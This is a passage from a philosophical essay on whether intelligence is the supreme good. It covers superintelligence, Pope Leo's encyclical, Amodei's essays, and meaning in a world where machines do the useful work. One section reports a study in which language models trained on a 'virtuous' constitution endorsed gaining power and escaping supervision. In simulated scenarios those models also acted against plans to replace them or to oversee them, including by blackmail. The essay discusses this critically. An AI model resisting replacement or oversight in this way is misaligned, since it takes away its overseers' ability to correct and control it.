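The first three steps are convincing if "absolute" means that intelligence always wins when it conflicts with something else. Lexical priority had this problem, since it required a woman with many close friends to give them all up for a tiny gain in understanding. The steps show much less if somebody only wants *more* intelligence. A violinist can practise an hour longer each day without making music absolute, and the extra hour may replace only television.

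Leo's warning is also political. He thinks that once people see the human condition as an obstacle, they may justify "necessary sacrifices" and make the most vulnerable bear them. He also calls it "particularly insidious" to believe that people must earn or justify their own worth. Both fears are well founded, given the history of eugenics.

### From "often" to "never"

The fifth step is the weakest. Even if people often flourish through their limits, some limits may only harm them. Leo accepts technology that relieves suffering, so he agrees that we should remove some limits when we can. A woman who spends her days fighting malaria may become braver and more patient, but he would not refuse her a vaccine. We then need a way to tell which limits to keep, and knowing that people often flourish through their limits doesn't give us one.

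Living with limits also does not require being the most intelligent beings. A chess player is just as limited when a program can beat her, and her limits are more obvious. She still gets tired, loses her temper and has to choose between chess and seeing her sister. If people flourish through such limits, they could continue to do so alongside far cleverer machines, provided the machines left them alone.

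"Surpassed" could mean several things. If it means being outdone at any task, machines already outdo people at some, and the argument from limits gives no reason to mind. If it means having less worth than a cleverer being, Leo is right to resist the idea, but his support comes from his belief that nobody has to earn worth by performing well, not from the good that people get from their limits. If it means being replaced by machines, he has a strong case against it, because the people replaced would have claims of their own. This is also the reading that directly addresses Sutton's argument.

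In *Where the Pope is right about AI*, Orban replies as a transhumanist, someone who thinks we should use technology to overcome basic human limits. He agrees with Leo that if a measure shows human beings to be worthless, the measure is wrong. He also defends a right to live a dignified life without enhancement, even if most people choose to be enhanced. But he calls our limits "contingent rather than sacred" and asks whether they are a law of nature or only look like one. He warns against revering limits, citing parents who keep modern medicine from their children.

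The example of those parents isn't much of a problem for Leo, given what he accepts about relieving suffering, but Orban is right to demand a principle. Anyone who thinks our present abilities are the best ones faces a similar demand under the reversal test. Orban's own principle is no better, though, because a thing can be contingent and well worth keeping. A man may speak the dialect of his village only because he happened to be born there, and still reasonably be sorry if the dialect dies out.

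Orban compares Leo's rejection of transhumanism to the Church's condemnation of Galileo. The cases differ because Galileo's opponents were wrong about how the planets move, which a telescope could help to show, while no instrument will show whether it is better to be human or something else.

Some Christians think the Pope conceded too little to transhumanism. Christian Transhumanism's *On the Magnificence of Humanity* accepts his claim that people transcend themselves through "their fulfillment in love", but it describes Christian humanism as a Renaissance philosophy and doubts that it has the intellectual tools for a digital age. It doesn't explain which tools are missing. If love fulfils us, technology can help only in the way a hearing aid helps a deaf grandfather join in at dinner. A reader suggested that the movement speak of becoming "more fully human" instead of "more than human",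 which would be clearer and remove most of its disagreement with the Pope.

### Whether the conclusion needs God

Leo grounds human dignity in our being made in God's image. The philosopher Edward Harcourt thinks Leo is right about the dignity but does not need the theology. *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* argues that people's importance to each other doesn't depend on how well they think. Harcourt points out that we give people names instead of numbers, and that we treat a dead body with solemnity even though it has no intelligence left, while we treat a robot that has stopped working as rubbish. He borrows another example from the philosopher Cora Diamond. Nobody thinks it is fine to eat people who have already died, so the wrongness of killing can't be the only reason we don't eat people. The reason is that we don't see them as food at all.

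Diamond calls such habits "modes of response". Harcourt believes they are part of our biological endowment and come before any ethical theory or religion. Theories and creeds are attempts to put into words what we already know from living with one another.

He is surely right that atheists respond to people in this way, but the responses may not be reliable enough to do without support. Joshua Treviño's essay in Engelsberg Ideas begins with a letter that a man called Hilarion wrote from Alexandria in 1 BC, telling his pregnant wife to keep the baby if it was a boy and cast it out if it was a girl. Treviño says this was commonplace at the time. Hilarion presumably named his sons and buried his parents with solemnity, but this would not have protected a daughter.

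Harcourt admits that hostile ideologies can weaken our sense of one another's importance. We therefore need an argument to tell a sound response from a corrupted one. That argument could be religious, it could be Kant's, or it could start from the baby's need for care. So Harcourt shows that people without faith can begin where Leo does, but doesn't show that they can do without such an argument.

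His account does offer a good answer to Sutton. Humans can be special to one another even if they have no special place in the universe. A father who pulls his daughter out of a river doesn't need to believe that she objectively matters more than other children. In the same way, people can refuse to hand the world over to cleverer beings without first proving that humans are the best things in it.

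Treviño raises a difficulty for a different part of the encyclical, where Leo says that AI systems merely imitate intelligence and feel neither joy nor pain. Treviño agrees that machines will never share human nature, but he thinks this technical reasoning may be "overtaken by events", since sooner or later a system will make a plausible claim to be conscious. The argument about making intelligence absolute would still hold, because it is about what happens to people. The argument against succession would be harder to make, because if machines could be happy, their taking over might at least be good for them. It would still be wrong to push us aside for their sake, even if they would be happier than we are.

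### What is left of the three reasons

Leo's critique counts most strongly against the idea that more capable minds ought to succeed us, because that idea makes capability the basis for deserving a place in the world. It also counts against valuing intelligence for its own sake, at least when someone values it above everything else. It does not rule out the more modest view that each increase in intelligence has *some* value in itself, which we should weigh against other goods. But it is hard to see how such a modest value could justify a dangerous project.

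A simpler objection doesn't depend on Leo. The claim that intelligence is the supreme human good is about exercising it. If it were true, each of us would have reason to think harder, study more or perhaps take a pill that improved our memory, but not to build something else that thinks. A retired schoolteacher who loves geometry gains nothing from a machine that is better at it, unless she learns something from the machine. Even the strongest defence of the life of the intellect therefore supports only one half of Sutton's prize, becoming more intelligent, and not the other, creating more intelligent beings.

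People can hope that superintelligence will find cures without believing that intelligence is the supreme good, or even that it has any value apart from its results. A mother whose son has leukaemia wants him to live, and she doesn't care whether the cure comes from a genius, a machine or luck. Leo accepts technology that relieves suffering, so he doesn't disagree with her, but he also asks who controls the technology and whom it helps.

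Anyone who defends superintelligence as a means has to show that it would work, that the benefits are worth the danger, and that nothing safer would do as well. Even Amodei's version of the argument gives any one company only a limited reason to go ahead. He thinks market forces make AI development, and many of its benefits, more or less inevitable unless the risks derail everything. If he is right, those benefits don't depend on whether a particular company takes part.

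### How much intelligence can do

Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that a superintelligence would transform the world within days, and the other is that it would add very little. He asks instead what economists ask about labour or land: how much does one more unit help, given everything else? An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots is pointless once all the planes are taken. He lists five things that can limit intelligence in the same way:

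- The outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but not enough measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, safety trials and their own reluctance to change.
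- Physical laws don't bend. As Amodei puts it, "Pudding does not unstir."

He expects these limits to loosen over time, as clever systems design better experiments or build the instruments that collect the missing data. He is especially hopeful about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

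His evidence is suggestive. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the successful projects were also small and poorly funded. But each of these facts has another possible explanation. A scientist who has made one discovery finds it easier to get a good laboratory and good students, and an idea may look obvious in hindsight only because other tools have since arrived.

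The limits matter because a treatment has to get through every stage. In 2026 Amodei wrote that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline in America or Europe. Suppose testing and approval take seven and a half years, and finding the drug takes another five.

| | Finding the drug | Testing and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |
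| Finding is 10 times faster | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Finding is 100 times faster | 0.05 | 7.5 | 7.55 |
| Finding is 10 times faster, and testing takes half as long | 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 |

Making the search ten times faster saves four and a half years. Making it another ten times faster saves less than six months, whereas halving the testing time saves nearly four years. A patient waiting for the drug would therefore gain more from faster trials than from intelligence beyond that of a genius.

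The table leaves out the number of drugs. If the search goes ten times faster, researchers could find ten drugs instead of one. Many of the discoveries Amodei describes don't depend on each other, so teams could pursue them at the same time. But somebody has to test all ten drugs. Amodei fears that AI will "jam or overload" the present system, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments, once the simulations work. Reforms like these might make trials faster without making them more dangerous, and they would be worth having even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

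Like Chollet, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* doubts that one scale can rank every mind, so we have to ask which abilities would solve a given problem. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom and social skills", and the chapter criticizes enthusiasts for seldom explaining how superhuman skills of this kind would end poverty or climate change. It also argues that we don't know how to build a maximally intelligent system, and that such a system might calculate too slowly to be useful. Its account of the weaknesses of AI systems is already out of date in places, but its demand for specifics is still reasonable, especially when, as the chapter reports, some people propose using more energy now in the hope that a superintelligence will repair the climate later.

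Intelligence may well find better batteries, which would help with climate change. But when a government refuses to close its coal mines because the miners would vote against it, the obstacle is political opposition rather than the lack of a good plan.

In January 2026, Amodei turned from the benefits of AI to its risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Quartz quotes his view that it is "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to get. In a later essay on policy that year, he wrote of "the enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world" and warned that AI could help someone seize power suddenly. He gives the example of an army of automated drones, which might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would refuse.

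This makes the argument from cures less reassuring than it was in 2024. Several of the limits Amodei lists work mainly against people with good intentions. A doctor has to test her drug on volunteers, wait for the results and satisfy a regulator, while a general planning a coup doesn't need approval. So an increase in intelligence may bring dangers sooner than cures. Amodei proposes requiring outside tests of powerful models and letting governments block the ones that fail, while speeding up approval for medicines. That seems sensible, but in proposing it he concedes that more intelligence is not always an improvement.

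### Other things to aim at

If we want cures, we should compare superintelligence with other ways of getting them. Amodei mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that won its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry even though it can't run a company or write a novel. Perhaps a collection of such systems could do much of what he hopes for. He would reply that they only analyse data, and that a virtual biologist who could plan and direct experiments would achieve far more. He may be right, but even a virtual biologist wouldn't need to be better than people at everything.

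The economist Daron Acemoglu, replying to the encyclical in Social Europe, thinks that even Leo failed to ask what AI should be designed to do. The industry wants to imitate human abilities and automate human tasks. Acemoglu would rather build systems that complement people by doing what they can't. People learn from a few examples and by trying things out with one another, while AI models learn from huge amounts of data and are very good at finding patterns in it. He compares combining these abilities to the Chicago Bulls basketball team of the 1990s, which kept winning because Michael Jordan and his team-mates had different skills. Making Jordan copy the others would have been a mistake. An AI system might likewise help a nurse interpret symptoms or an electrician diagnose a fault.

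His argument from difference is not quite enough. Two things can work differently and still compete for the same job, as a tractor competes with a horse. And if machines improve at the things he says they do badly, such as original work, people will have less to add. His stronger argument is that designers have a choice. He says that four decades of digital automation have concentrated the gains at the top without much productivity growth, and he wants antitrust action, public investment and stronger rights for workers to push the technology in another direction.

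Complementing people can't be the final aim any more than intelligence can. If a machine working alone found a cure for leukaemia, it would be perverse to reject the cure because no person had helped find it. But Acemoglu is right to ask first what would be good for people and then look for a machine that would help.

We might also try to build a machine that is wise as well as clever. Harcourt says that a robot that destroyed humanity to make paperclips, as in Bostrom's example, would be "super stupid" because it could not judge what was worth doing. But in June 2026 a group of researchers argued that a machine fit to flourish by Aristotle's standards would resist our control, so a more Aristotelian machine may not be as safe as it sounds.

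Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on different constitutions, or sets of written principles. The virtuous constitution required a model to be honest, temperate and just, and to pursue excellence in projects that suited its abilities, with autonomy, dignity and a sense of its own worth. The subordinate constitution drew on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", whose goals come from someone else. A third, generic constitution required only that a model be a helpful and harmless assistant.

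To train a model, the researchers took a request, such as how to steal one's grandfather's wallet, and an answer that complied with it. They had an AI model criticise and rewrite the answer using the constitution, then trained the target model on the result. Afterwards, they asked the trained models whether they would endorse 779 statements about topics such as gaining power, escaping supervision and becoming more intelligent.

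At every level of training, the virtuous models gave the largest share of risky answers and the subordinate models the smallest. But on a test of whether they would help with weapons, harassment or cybercrime, the virtuous models did about as well as the generic ones. The subordinate models did worse than both, which makes sense because a model that never questions orders will also obey a criminal.

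Larger models showed a similar contrast in simulated jobs. In 240 scenarios, a model read an inbox containing news about its own future, such as the organisation's plan to replace it or to have someone approve its actions. The virtuous models acted against such decisions more often than the subordinate ones.

It is not very surprising that a model trained to value its autonomy defends it. But the pattern also appeared in models whose safety training covered only requests like the one about the wallet, so the constitution seems to have shaped their answers on quite different subjects. A more serious problem is that arguing with a manager or asking him to reconsider counted as resistance, just as blackmailing him did. We would be frightened of an employee who used blackmail, but we would usually be glad of one who raised objections.

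The models were also far from superintelligent, so the warning about superintelligence is an extrapolation. Del Pinal and colleagues worry that a virtuous machine would be able to decide for itself how we lived. They don't claim that it would harm us. It might choose to let us flourish, but this would no longer be entirely up to us.

They assume that accepting control means giving up self-respect, though they agree that other accounts of flourishing deserve study. MacIntyre's is an obvious candidate. He thought that independent reasoners still need friends to correct them, and he counted the ability to accept help gracefully among the virtues. A good surgeon lets her colleagues review her operations, including the successful ones, because she cares about her patients and knows that she can be wrong. Accepting their review does not make her a slave. If a machine could be like her, it would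 accept correction but would not obey a criminal. But a surgeon's colleagues understand surgery. If the machine's mind were as far beyond ours as Agar imagined, we might be unable to tell whether it was right to overrule us.

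## Human life if machines do the useful work

If a superintelligence were safe and could do everything useful better than we can, human intelligence and efficiency would have almost no value as means. Anyone who prized them for their results would then have to say what else a good life contains. Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), calls such a world "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose in it would require human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, says Bostrom hopes that considering such an extreme case will separate the basic things we value, as a particle accelerator separates the parts of matter.

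### Losing a job and losing the point

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines have taken over paid work. In deep redundancy, they have also removed the need for nearly everything else people do for a purpose, including looking after themselves.

If a machine took the job of a woman who swims every morning to keep fit, but she still had an income, she would have the same reason to swim and more time for it. In the deep case, tiny robots condition her body while she sleeps, so swimming does nothing for her health. She may still go because she likes the cold water or because a friend will be there, but if she only ever swam for her health, she no longer has a reason to go. Studying French would also be pointless as a way to learn it if a machine could put the language straight into her brain.

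Arena Magazine reports Bostrom's view that many activities we consider valuable in themselves appeal to us in large part because they are useful, and lose their appeal when they no longer are. A swimmer can test this now by asking whether she would still swim if her doctor told her it did her no good.

Bostrom thinks the loss of paid work is a relatively superficial problem. He proposes a culture of leisure that would teach people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. A review by Bayesian Investor (2024) highlights his point that we don't consider children or retired people failures for not having jobs. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a retired postman can look back on forty years of delivering letters and a schoolgirl expects to use some of what she learns. The economist John Maynard Keynes was gloomier. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can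 do the work* quotes his complaint that we have learned for too long "to strive and not to enjoy", and that the idle rich of his day set a depressing example.

### What people get from a job besides money

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job provides hidden benefits as well as an income: a timetable, contact with others, a shared purpose, an identity and something to do. A baker who loses his job loses his wages, his reason to get up at four, the colleagues he jokes with, his part in feeding the town and his answer when a stranger asks what he does. Another psychologist, Fryer, replied that losing these benefits doesn't explain all the harm, because unemployment also takes away people's control over their lives. If control matters most, a secure income might protect the baker better than a new timetable.

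In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked how much paid work people need to get its psychological benefit. They used a British survey that questioned the same households repeatedly between 2009 and 2018. Their sample contained 84,993 people of working age, of whom 71,113 took part at least twice. They compared people with themselves at different times to avoid mistaking lasting differences between people with and without jobs for the effect of a job. They also allowed for changes in health and household income.

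The researchers measured mental health on a scale from 0 to 36 and life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average gain when people without jobs started work. "Inactive" people were not looking for work, for example because they were ill or caring for a family. Figures in brackets are uncertain enough that they may reflect no change.

| Before starting work | Mental health, up to 8 hours a week | Mental health, 36 to 40 hours | Life satisfaction, up to 8 hours |
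|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | 1.11 | 1.78 | 0.52 |
| Unemployed women | 0.93 | 1.16 | (0.06) |
| Inactive men | (0.38) | (0.64) | 0.34 |
| Inactive women | 0.83 | 0.73 | (−0.03) |

Among people who already had jobs, the number of hours made little difference to mental health. Kamerāde and colleagues concluded that about one day of work a week is enough for most people, and suggested sharing out the available work if machines make it scarce. The Independent's *Work just one day a week for peak mental health benefits* reported that the first eight hours reduced the risk of mental health problems by 30 per cent. That sounds more dramatic than the average gain of about one point out of 36, which the researchers call relatively small. One day may be too little for unemployed men, whose estimated gain was larger in full-time work, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

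Company, a sense of purpose or being able to say that one has a job seem more likely explanations for the benefit than money or routine. Money alone probably does not explain it, because the researchers allowed for household income. The routine of work probably does not either, because a job that takes up one day a week leaves the other six as empty as before.

We can learn little from this evidence about a world without work, because the unemployed today live among people who have jobs. An unemployed man's friends are busy during the day, and his neighbours may think he is lazy. If nobody had a job, he would have company and would not need to explain why he wasn't working. The study also left out full-time students and retired people, the two groups we least expect to work. Everyone in the study who found a job was doing something that an employer wanted done. A woman paid to sort papers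 that a machine had already sorted might not benefit from the job at all once she found out.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, think that automation threatens another good, achievement. They judge the size of an achievement by four things:

- the value of what the person produces
- how far the result is due to her own actions and not to luck
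- what it cost her in effort, time, attention or training
- whether she did it voluntarily

These are considerations to weigh together, not strict requirements. Someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, and so has someone who wins a game that benefits nobody.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens the first three even when people keep their jobs. In an Amazon warehouse, for example, an algorithm plans the route and a worker walks it. She contributes less to the result than if she had planned the route herself, and she no longer has to think about it. She may be more tired, but she has put her effort into a less valuable task. Supervising a machine is better than following its instructions, but even the designers of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, did not work out its winning moves.

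They consider four remedies, all with drawbacks. Employers could offer more independence and companionship, though these may seem hollow to someone whose task is trivial. Workers could add a human touch, such as carving a pattern on a machine-made chair, if customers want it. People could take pride in what their team achieves, provided their own part in it feels essential. Or they could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family life. This last remedy seems the most promising, but they admit that machines may take over there too.

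*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply, accepts that automation threatens achievement but argues that talk of "gaps" rests on several ambiguities. People can also lose some achievements without having fewer overall. An automatic telescope saves an astronomer from sitting up all night in the cold, and she may discover more as a result, but only while there is still something left for her to discover.

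Danaher and Nyholm begin with Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion at Go. He lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. But by Danaher and Nyholm's own four tests, AlphaGo did not diminish his victories over other people. Those victories were as difficult as ever, he won them by his own skill, and he played voluntarily. The fourth test is the value of the result, and they already considered the result of a Go match neither good nor bad for the world. So either his despair was a mistake, or being the best matters in a way that the four tests leave out.

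Being outplayed by machines probably matters to a champion, but most players were never going to be the best. A woman who plays Go at her local club already knew that thousands of people could beat her.

A more worrying implication of their account is that all human effort might be arbitrary in a world of deep redundancy. They say that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and this seems right about a man who washes the dishes with one hand tied behind his back. But if a machine would wash them perfectly, washing them with both hands also makes the task arbitrarily harder.

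### Nothing left but games

Bernard Suits called a life of playing games "the ideal of existence". He thought that choosing unnecessary obstacles was what made something a game. *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) describes the world he imagined, in which machines obey people's thoughts and do all the work, and people have solved their personal problems and know everything there is to know. Art has gone too, because it needs hopes and fears, moral dilemmas and flaws of character, as Suits explains in a passage quoted in Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*. Only games remain. For example, a carpenter who could have a house just by thinking of it builds one by hand because that takes more skill.

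Suits seems to have left a good deal out. The supper with an old friend that began this inquiry and lying in the sun are not games, because nobody puts obstacles in the way of them. At most, he has shown that all *striving* would be a kind of play.

In the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka explains why such striving could still be worth something. He thinks difficult activities are good in themselves, partly because they involve organising many steps towards one end. He illustrates this with a scoring system that he admits is artificial. Each goal a person achieves earns one point, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are therefore worth 7 points. If two goals are means to each of two others, and all six are means to the last, the first four earn 1 point each, the next two earn 3 each and the last earns 7, for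 a total of 17. The last goal may be as trivial as getting a ball into a hole.

Critics find a life of playing games empty. As the philosopher Deborah Vossen describes their complaint, the players would eventually see that their games served no valuable end, and would then have to choose between "oblivion or delusion" (Research Outreach, 2020). Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) makes the milder point that nothing of value depends on who wins. But this is already true of a tennis match between friends, and few of them enjoy it less because it meets no practical need.

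Hurka has a more careful version of the objection. He argues that if two activities are equally difficult and only one produces something good, that one is better in itself as well as in its results. He thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. In Suits's Utopia, a woman could play at being a doctor and follow all the same procedures as a real one, but she could not cure anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. So the people there would lack the real good of bringing about good things that would not have existed without them.

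But this is a poor reason to keep the world as it is. Hurka compares it with Moore's point that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, because it would contain no real pain. He thinks a world without need could still be better on balance, and this seems right. A doctor wants to be useful because she wants people to be well, so wanting malaria back in order to be useful would defeat her purpose.

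It may be harder to enjoy games when there is nothing else to do. A game of Go after a day of necessary work may be enjoyable partly because of that work. Yorke argues that we can't imagine what games people would play in a world without necessary work, and so have no good reason to accept that playing them is the ideal life.

He also asks whether people born into Suits's Utopia would be playing voluntarily, and answers that they could choose to stop using the machines and work instead. This doesn't quite solve the problem. A woman who grows her own potatoes, but could turn the machines back on whenever she felt hungry, has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, so by Suits's definition she seems to be playing at farming. To work in earnest, she would have to give up the machines for good, which few people would want to do.

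### Loving what one cannot improve

Bostrom is more hopeful than Suits's critics and thinks life could include more than games. According to Hammerton, Bostrom expects people in a post-instrumental world to have intense pleasure and experiences of great beauty, with improved minds to appreciate them. Machines could also give people tasks that stretch their abilities, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose.

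Some people would still feel that their lives had no meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Nobody could do this if human effort made no difference. Bostrom replies that a person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and he asks why that isn't enough.

Loving other people sometimes seems to be enough to give life meaning now. A bedridden woman who can do nothing for her grandchildren may still follow their lives with great interest and love, and it would be cruel and false to tell her that her life had lost its meaning. But she would help them if she could, and she may have helped bring up their parents. It is less clear what love would be like between people who had never been able to do anything for each other.

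Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for how much lost meaning. As with understanding and friendship, the amount of pleasure needed depends on whether we add the values of pleasure and meaning or multiply them.

### Being needed by someone in particular

Bostrom doubts that even parents will still be needed, though many parents would say their children will need them whatever machines can do. The Independent quotes his suggestion that a superintelligence could build "a perfect parent substitute", in which case parents who insisted on raising their children themselves would slightly harm them.

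Even without machines, someone else could often do a parent's job better. A girl's father may be less patient than the nursery teacher next door, and nobody thinks he should hand his daughter over to her, though he should let a surgeon take out the girl's appendix. Parents can reasonably keep a task that someone else would do slightly better, unless the child would suffer badly for it. If machines were far better at spotting meningitis, a good father would let them check for it, and he would lose one way of being useful to his daughter.

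A father would still be needed in some ways if machines did the useful work. When his daughter wakes from a nightmare, she wants him, even if someone else could comfort her more skilfully. However, a girl whom a machine had comforted since birth would presumably call for the machine. People come to need each other in particular through years of baths, meals and bad nights, and a machine could take over many of these. It could not acquire the past that a father and daughter already share, but if it cared for a child from birth, it could prevent her and her father from building much of a shared past.

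Some things depend on who does them, so a machine can't take them over by being more capable. If a man forgets his wife's birthday, a machine may write a better apology than he can, but it can't apologise for him, because he is the one who forgot. Nor can it keep his promises to her, or forgive him on her behalf if he breaks them. The Independent gives a child's drawing for her parents as another example. They want the horse she drew, even though a machine could draw a much better one.

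Being needed at home may not be enough for everyone. The inactive women in the British study, some of whom were caring for their families, had better mental health on average when they took a job of a few hours a week. But the group also included women who were ill or on maternity leave, so we can't tell how much the carers gained. We also don't know whether the carers wanted to be useful to more people or just to get out of the house.

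A need can also bring together people who would not otherwise have met. Suppose a widower's neighbour drives him to the hospital every week, and they talk on the way. If he gets a self-driving car, he no longer has to ask her for lifts, which may be a relief to them both. She might still come round, and he would then know that she came for his company. But they might also see much less of each other, because neither would have an excuse to visit.
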